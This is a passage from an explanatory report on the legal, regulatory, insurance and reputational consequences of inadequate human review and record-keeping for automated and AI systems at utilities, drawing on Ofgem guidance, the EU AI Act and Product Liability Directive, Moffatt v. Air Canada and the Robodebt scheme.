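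The supplier's licence is binding, however. If its software treats customers unfairly in breach of a licence condition, Ofgem won't accept the use of AI as an excuse or as a reason for leniency. An auditor should therefore list breaches of binding rules separately from departures from good practice. A missing record may only be a departure from good practice, but it can leave the supplier unable to defend itself against an accusation that it broke a binding rule.

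### Industry's objections

Energy UK, the energy industry's trade association, objected to an earlier draft of Ofgem's AI guidance in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025). Some of its members thought the draft was too prescriptive about policies and management and implied a way of running a company that wouldn't suit every business. Energy UK wanted Ofgem to write that companies "could", rather than "should", consider certain practices. It also asked Ofgem to confirm that failing to follow the guidance would not by itself lead to enforcement.

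Ofgem's current text is less strict than the draft passages Energy UK criticised. Ofgem had expected organisations to appoint an AI officer, but in the 2026 version it asks them to consider the benefits of having one. It also accepts that small organisations may govern AI less formally. This seems sensible, because a supplier with 30 employees can know who is responsible for its software without creating a new post.

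The objection is much weaker for records. Ofgem prefers to regulate outcomes and let companies choose their methods, but it can do that only if someone can establish what the outcomes were. Companies with more freedom to choose their own safeguards should have to produce more evidence that those safeguards work.

Energy UK also raised a fairness problem. The guidance is for everyone who uses AI in the energy sector, but if it became compulsory, Ofgem might be able to enforce it only against licensed companies. A licensed supplier could then face stricter rules than an unlicensed firm that offers customers a similar service. Some members also worried about being held accountable for AI used by organisations they have to deal with, such as the bodies that administer industry codes, which companies can't replace as they could a model supplier.

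### What counts as enough evidence

Ofgem's next step was *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that ran from 17 June to 12 August. AI assurance here means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, such as laws, standards or a company's own values. Assurance covers a system from design to retirement. An audit is one way to provide it. Ofgem's other examples include decision logs, stress tests, incident reports and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

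Ofgem acknowledged that the sector had no shared understanding of how much evidence is enough. Its early discussions also suggested that companies had few ways to monitor AI in real time and found it hard to fit AI into their existing safety procedures. In the call for input, Ofgem asked, among other things, whether energy-specific guidance would help and how rigorous assurance should be for safety-critical uses. It did not propose any new requirements.

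The responses differ on how far Ofgem should go. Oxera, an economics consultancy, supports a framework designed for the energy market. Frontier Economics advises against universal error rates, and against a new assurance regime until there is evidence that one is needed. Frontier would have companies with higher-impact systems explain the benefit they expect, the alternatives they considered, how the system performs and how they treat customers it harms.

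Frontier Economics is right that no single error rate suits every use. An error rate of 1% might be acceptable for reminder letters but would mean 1,000 wrong disconnections in the earlier example. A company could instead set a limit for each use, and give its reasons, before the audit begins, so that it can't choose limits to fit the auditor's results.

The consultancy also separates three questions that auditors can easily confuse: whether the company was reasonable to introduce the system, whether the system still performs as expected, and what the company owes a customer it has harmed. Suppose a supplier tests a tariff adviser thoroughly and it helps 50,000 households, but its bad advice costs one family £300. The supplier may owe the family £300 even though introducing the adviser was reasonable. If the auditor finds that 2,000 other families received the same bad advice and the supplier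 ignored their complaints, the supplier has also failed on the second question.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its topics include policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of problems. Ofgem mentions it as one framework that may help companies demonstrate responsible practice. The International Organization for Standardization, which co-publishes the standard, doesn't certify anyone. Separate certification firms do this by examining a company's documents, interviewing staff and checking samples of its work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

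The certificate is evidence that the company had a working system for managing AI when the auditors visited. Such a system requires the company to assess risks and correct known problems, which makes it less likely to leave an audit finding unaddressed for two years. Ofgem may also consider a company's adherence to standards when it judges compliance with the law.

Certification doesn't show how often a model is wrong. Suppose a certified company's arrears model proposes wrong disconnections 2% of the time and its reviewers catch 10% of those errors. The company could still have assessed the risk, assigned an owner and held every required meeting. The certification auditor checks that such procedures exist and that staff follow them, but doesn't have to test 3,000 disconnections or plant errors among the reviewers' cases to see how many they catch.

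A company chooses which activities its certificate covers, so it could have one for its customer service chatbot but not for the software that cuts off supply. It also has to list which of the standard's suggested controls it uses and explain why it leaves others out.

A utility buying software from a certified supplier should therefore ask to see the scope of the certificate, the list of controls and the most recent audit findings. It should also test the software on its own past cases. A model that performed well for a company whose customers mostly pay by direct debit may do much worse where many customers pay cash at a shop and the payments take three days to arrive.

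## What a company faces when review or records are missing

An audit finding has little effect on a company until somebody acts on it. Suppose an electricity company wrongly cuts off a home overnight, and a man who depends on a breathing machine ends up in hospital. The regulator may fine the company, the man may sue it, and its insurer may refuse to pay. Each outcome depends partly on who has to prove what.

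| Consequence | Who must prove what | What a missing record can do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's penalty | The regulator usually has to show a breach, but under the GDPR the company must be able to demonstrate compliance | It can be a breach in itself |
| Compensation scheme | Depends on the scheme; the company often has to find the people affected | The company may have to pay people it didn't harm |
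| Negligence claim | The injured person must show carelessness, harm and a link between them | A court may infer that the evidence would have hurt the company |
| EU product liability claim | The injured person must show a defect, harm and a link, but not carelessness | A court may presume the defect |
| Refused cost recovery | The utility generally has to justify the cost | Shareholders pay instead of customers |
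| Lost insurance cover | The company shows that the policy covers the loss; the insurer shows that an exclusion applies | The company may be unable to show what caused the loss |
| Lost trust | Nobody has to prove anything | The company can't refute a false accusation |

Missing evidence normally hurts whoever has the burden of proof, which in a lawsuit is usually the customer. Several rules shift part of that burden to the company because it holds most of the evidence about its own software. Without these rules, companies could benefit from keeping poor records.

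### Penalties under the AI Act

Origin Energy's A$17 million penalty was for breaking energy rules, and a utility can expect most of its penalties to come from rules that aren't specific to AI. The EU AI Act adds separate fines. Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act, lists three levels of maximum fine. Each level is set as a fixed amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, and for larger companies the higher of the two applies.

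| Breach | Maximum fine | Maximum for a utility with a turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a prohibited way | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €140 million |
| Breaking most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |

According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26 fall in the middle level of fines. A utility that deletes a high-risk system's logs too early could therefore be fined up to 3% of its turnover. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such fines can't apply before December 2027, when those duties begin.

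If an authority asks how reviewers checked 600 disconnections and the company has lost the records, it is safer for a manager to admit that than to describe what the reviewers were supposed to do as if they had done it.

### Negligence and the nominal reviewer

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused the harm. American courts sometimes judge the amount of care with the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

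B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

In the disconnection example, a clerk's approval of every case would not be enough to show that the company took care. Suppose the clerk spent six seconds on each case, which cost 8p and caught 5% of the errors. A ten-minute review would have cost £7.92 more and caught 60%. With an error rate of 2% and a loss of £2,000 per error, the longer review would have prevented a further 0.02 × 0.55 × £2,000 = £22 of expected loss per case. This is more than the extra £7.92, so the company was negligent by this test.

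Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden of taking precautions (B) is often hard to define for AI. If a hospital buys a model because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its output, however long they spend. A court then has to consider other precautions, such as a better screen or more testing. Htin proposes that deployers should be considered negligent if they add a human reviewer without designing the work around human abilities. Htin also proposes that if nobody can explain a harm, the developer should be presumed negligent unless it shows that it followed a recognised standard.

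These are proposals, although Htin cites a Texas law that already protects developers who follow recognised frameworks. The part about deployers is sound because it addresses the conditions of review. The protection for following a standard is more doubtful, since a company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

Many American utilities have approved tariffs that make them liable for interruptions only if they were grossly negligent, so a utility that was merely careless may escape liability. A customer of such a utility would need strong evidence of gross negligence, such as a monthly report that showed managers that clerks were approving disconnections in six seconds.

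### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to Air Canada's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that they couldn't. Moffatt booked flights, applied six days later and didn't get the reduced fare.

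Moffatt had to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities (that it was more likely than not), and had kept a screenshot. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

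Missing evidence weakened Air Canada's case on several points. The airline relied on the terms of its contract but didn't produce them, so that defence failed. It disputed the amount but gave no figure for the bereavement fare, although it was in the best position to know. The tribunal therefore drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. Air Canada also said it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon, but had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

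In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's ruling in that case "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

The reasoning would still be awkward for a utility that cut off a customer's power on Wednesday after its chatbot had promised that the power would stay on until Friday. The customer may have a screenshot of one sentence. Only a stored copy of the whole conversation would show whether the chatbot had attached a condition not shown in the screenshot.

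### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It applies, through national laws, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Its definition of a product explicitly includes software and electricity. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introduction says that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers.

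A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the man with the breathing machine sues the supplier of the arrears model.

1. He presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the disconnection notice and his medical records.
2. The court orders the supplier to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form.
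3. If the supplier doesn't comply, the court presumes that the model was defective. It does the same if he shows that the model broke mandatory rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
5. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, he has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.
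6. The supplier can produce evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

The injured person could still lose, because it is unclear whether a model that only proposes disconnections is unsafe in the directive's sense. The supplier could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It couldn't avoid liability by arguing that a clerk at the utility should have noticed the error, because another party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

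A utility that merely uses the software isn't its manufacturer, so a claimant would have to sue the utility on other grounds. But a company counts as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's product and puts it into service. A utility that retrains a demand forecasting model to select homes for disconnection might therefore take on the supplier's liability.

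The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Only individuals can claim for their own harm, but an insurer or heir can take over a claim, and a representative can bring one on an individual's behalf.

| What faulty software causes | Can the person harmed claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured when a ventilator loses power | Yes |
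| A customer develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A power surge destroys a family's television | Yes |
| The same surge destroys a bakery's oven | No, because the oven is used only for work |
| A household pays £300 too much | No |
| An applicant doesn't get a job | No, unless it leads to a harm the directive covers |

The directive therefore does not cover most pricing and employment errors that a utility's software might make, or a wrong disconnection that causes only inconvenience.

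People have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable, and the right generally expires after ten years. A supplier that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum may have nothing to disclose in year four. It is unclear whether courts would then presume a defect, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the supplier's disposal. Even if they didn't, the supplier would have no evidence to rebut the other presumptions.

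### Robodebt

The costliest example of automation without adequate checks is Robodebt, a government scheme. Australia's Department of Human Services used it between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It didn't use AI; the Royal Commission that investigated it described "a system of business rules" that couldn't depart from its instructions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

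The scheme relied on income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year, so the software divided the income equally among the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and received benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She would get a demand for A$5,850, and perhaps a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing. Peter Whiteford, an expert adviser to the Royal Commission, told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he first warned about the problem in 2017.

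Before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records for years, and its staff reviewed the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for pay details. The Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how Robodebt removed most of this work. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and the aim was to involve almost no staff. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

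Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. People had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

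Adding a clerk to approve each demand would not have been enough. The department ran a manual version in 2015 that also relied on the tax data when people didn't respond. The older reviews had worked because staff could find out when a person had earned the money.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely said that how income was assessed wouldn't change. An administrative tribunal later rejected averaged debts in many cases, but the scheme continued until November 2019.

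The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) gives the main figures.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money it recovered | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | About A$112 million | People who had repaid money |
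| New settlement, approved in June 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation | About 125,000 registered claimants |

The government also cancelled the debts and repaid what it had wrongly recovered. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure appears to combine the cancelled debts with the two settlements, although the government had collected less than half of those debts. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.41 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

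Money was a poor remedy for many of those affected. SBS News reported that about 45% of people in the first settlement received less than A$100. The court noted many documented cases of deaths connected to demands, and the new settlement lets some bereaved relatives and partners claim for psychiatric illness.

The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes was dismayed by "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). She found that the ombudsman and other watchdogs had done nothing effective to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publication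 of the rules behind them, and a body to monitor and audit them.

A utility can make the same mistake with bills that was made with benefits. Software that estimates past use, demands payment and disconnects anyone who can't disprove the estimate would also put the burden of proof on the people with the fewest records.

### When customers don't have to pay

A monopoly utility usually recovers its costs through its prices, so it may expect customers to pay for its mistakes. Regulators can prevent it from charging customers for imprudent costs by disallowing them. In the United States, the utility generally has to show that its spending was reasonable, though some states presume that it was until somebody raises serious doubts. The regulator judges a spending decision by what managers knew or should have known at the time, not by how it turned out.

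Suppose a model recommends replacing 200 transformers, and the utility spends $40 million replacing them. It has inspection reports for 150, but for the other 50 it has only the model's scores, and nobody kept the data used to produce those scores. The regulator might allow $30 million and refuse the rest. Shareholders would lose $10 million, plus the return they would have earned on it, which at 5% is $500,000 in the first year.

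Good records can also protect a utility from being judged by hindsight. If it leaves the power on before a windstorm and a line starts a fire, the decision will look wrong afterward. Records of the forecasts its managers saw, and of why they trusted or doubted them, may be the utility's only evidence that the decision was reasonable at the time.

The costs that regulators stop a utility from recovering can be large even in ordinary cases that don't involve AI. Moritz (2026), in *Regulators cut $500 million from Eversource's storm cost recovery*, reports that Connecticut's regulators let Eversource recover about $500 million less in storm costs than it had requested. Such a reduction isn't in itself a finding of imprudence, since regulators can refuse costs for other reasons.

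### Insurance exclusions

An insurance policy may pay for a lawsuit, but some policies exclude losses involving AI. American insurers can now add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to general liability policies. Other exclusions are broader and cover any loss that arises from the use of AI. For a utility, the generative AI exclusion might rule out a claim about a chatbot's false promise but leave the arrears model covered. A broader exclusion could rule out both, and could also lead to a dispute about whether fixed-rule software, such as Origin's, counts as AI.

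Records help establish what caused a loss. If an insurer blamed the arrears model for a disconnection that began with a mistyped meter reading, the company could rerun the model with the correct reading and argue that the typing error caused the loss. Without the original data, it couldn't make that argument. The insurer might still reply that AI was partly responsible, so before buying the policy, the company should ask how its AI exclusion treats losses that AI only partly caused.

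An insurer may try to reduce or refuse payment if the company overstated its human review when it applied for cover, for example by writing that a person reviews every disconnection when each review lasts six seconds. Whether the insurer succeeds depends on the policy, the law and how misleading the statement was. Insurance often doesn't cover regulators' fines in any case.

Htin thinks insurers could improve safety, because they collect accident data from many companies and can reward precautions with lower premiums. Suppose a utility pays £500,000 a year for insurance, or £420,000 if it regularly tests its reviewers with planted errors. If the tests cost £30,000 a year, the utility saves £50,000 by running them. But if the insurer gives the discount to any company that ticks a box marked "human oversight", the discount gives companies little reason to run the tests.

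### What evidence there is on reputation

Companies often list lost trust among the main risks of AI, but the loss is hard to measure. Customer retention doesn't measure trust in a local monopoly, because customers can't leave, and customers who leave a competitive supplier may be leaving because of its prices.

A fair estimate of how many customers a supplier lost because of a scandal requires a comparison with similar suppliers. Suppose 4% of its one million customers leave in the three months after the scandal, compared with 3% at similar suppliers, and the rates were equal before. The scandal may have driven away 10,000 customers. If each brought in £40 of profit a year, the supplier lost £400,000 a year, which could be less than the fine.

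A fall in a company's share price can reflect several things at once. If a company worth £5 billion falls by 4% on a day when similar companies fall by 3%, the unexplained loss is £50 million. If investors expect a £20 million fine and £20 million in compensation, those account for £40 million of it, which leaves at most £10 million for lost trust.

The best-documented cases don't show a clear loss of customers. When The Times exposed British Gas's forced meter installations in February 2023, energy bills were exceptionally high and few suppliers offered cheaper deals, so the number of customers who switched would have been a poor measure of anger. The Origin case suggests that complaints are unreliable too, because most of the people affected never made one. Trust surveys would be better evidence if they asked the same questions before and after an event and included other suppliers.

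The Australian media carried many stories about wrong Robodebt debts in December 2016 and January 2017, but ministers defended the scheme and it continued for almost three more years. A utility's board would be unwise to rely on fear of bad publicity to get its software corrected, or to justify the cost of human review by the number of customers it might lose without it.

### Does review mainly shift the blame?

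Critics of human review argue that it protects the company more than the public. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a faulty system, as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator may allow the faulty system to remain in use.

The usual example is the fatal crash of an Uber test car. Htin notes that prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin also writes that social workers who use risk scores are blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child is hurt, and for discrimination if they follow a score that is biased. A clerk who reviews disconnections for people with medical needs is in much the same position.

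The law gives employees some protection from civil claims, because their employer is generally liable for what they do in the course of their work. The man in hospital would normally sue the electricity company rather than the clerk. But the company could still dismiss the clerk, and the clerk could still face a criminal charge.

Senior people can also be blamed if investigators get the documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it over Robodebt. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, and referred nobody for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

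The criticism is therefore much weaker when the reviewer has both time and authority. A company can reduce the danger by recording who set the workload as well as who approved the case. If a clerk had 27 seconds for a case and missed a note about a ventilator, the record should name the manager who assigned 300 cases a day. The company can also promise not to punish reviewers for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, as the Platform Work Directive requires for people who oversee platforms' software.

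### Do detailed logs help the other side?

A company's lawyers may object to detailed logs because opponents can demand them in court. Robodebt lends this objection some support. The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants hadn't seen when they settled for A$112 million. The documents supported an allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or hadn't cared. A new settlement raised the total to as much as A$660.5 million.

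Those documents were expensive because officials had not acted on the warnings they received. If the government had acted on the 2014 legal advice, the same file would have been evidence of good administration. Hiding the evidence also delayed the end of the scheme, so more people received unlawful demands.

Whether missing logs cost or save an ordinary company money depends on how often it is at fault. Suppose 100 customers each claim £2,000 for a wrong disconnection, and the company was at fault in 20 cases. With good logs, it pays £40,000. Without them, a tribunal might believe 60 of the customers, and the company would pay £120,000. If it had been at fault in 70 cases, good logs would raise the bill from £120,000 to £140,000. Good logs therefore save careful companies money but make careless ones pay more, which is a good reason for regulators to require them.

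That comparison leaves out people who would never have complained if the company hadn't found the error in its own logs. Good records increase what an honest company pays these people, but they can also limit a compensation scheme to the people affected. If a billing fault caused 200 out of 10,000 customers to be wrongly disconnected, a company that can identify them might pay £300 each, or £60,000 in total. If it can't, offering the same amount to all 10,000 would cost £3 million.

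A company can legitimately delete records on a fixed schedule, and data protection law often requires it to. But if it deletes records because a claim is likely, a court may draw an adverse inference or impose a penalty, and the customer may still have evidence, such as a screenshot.
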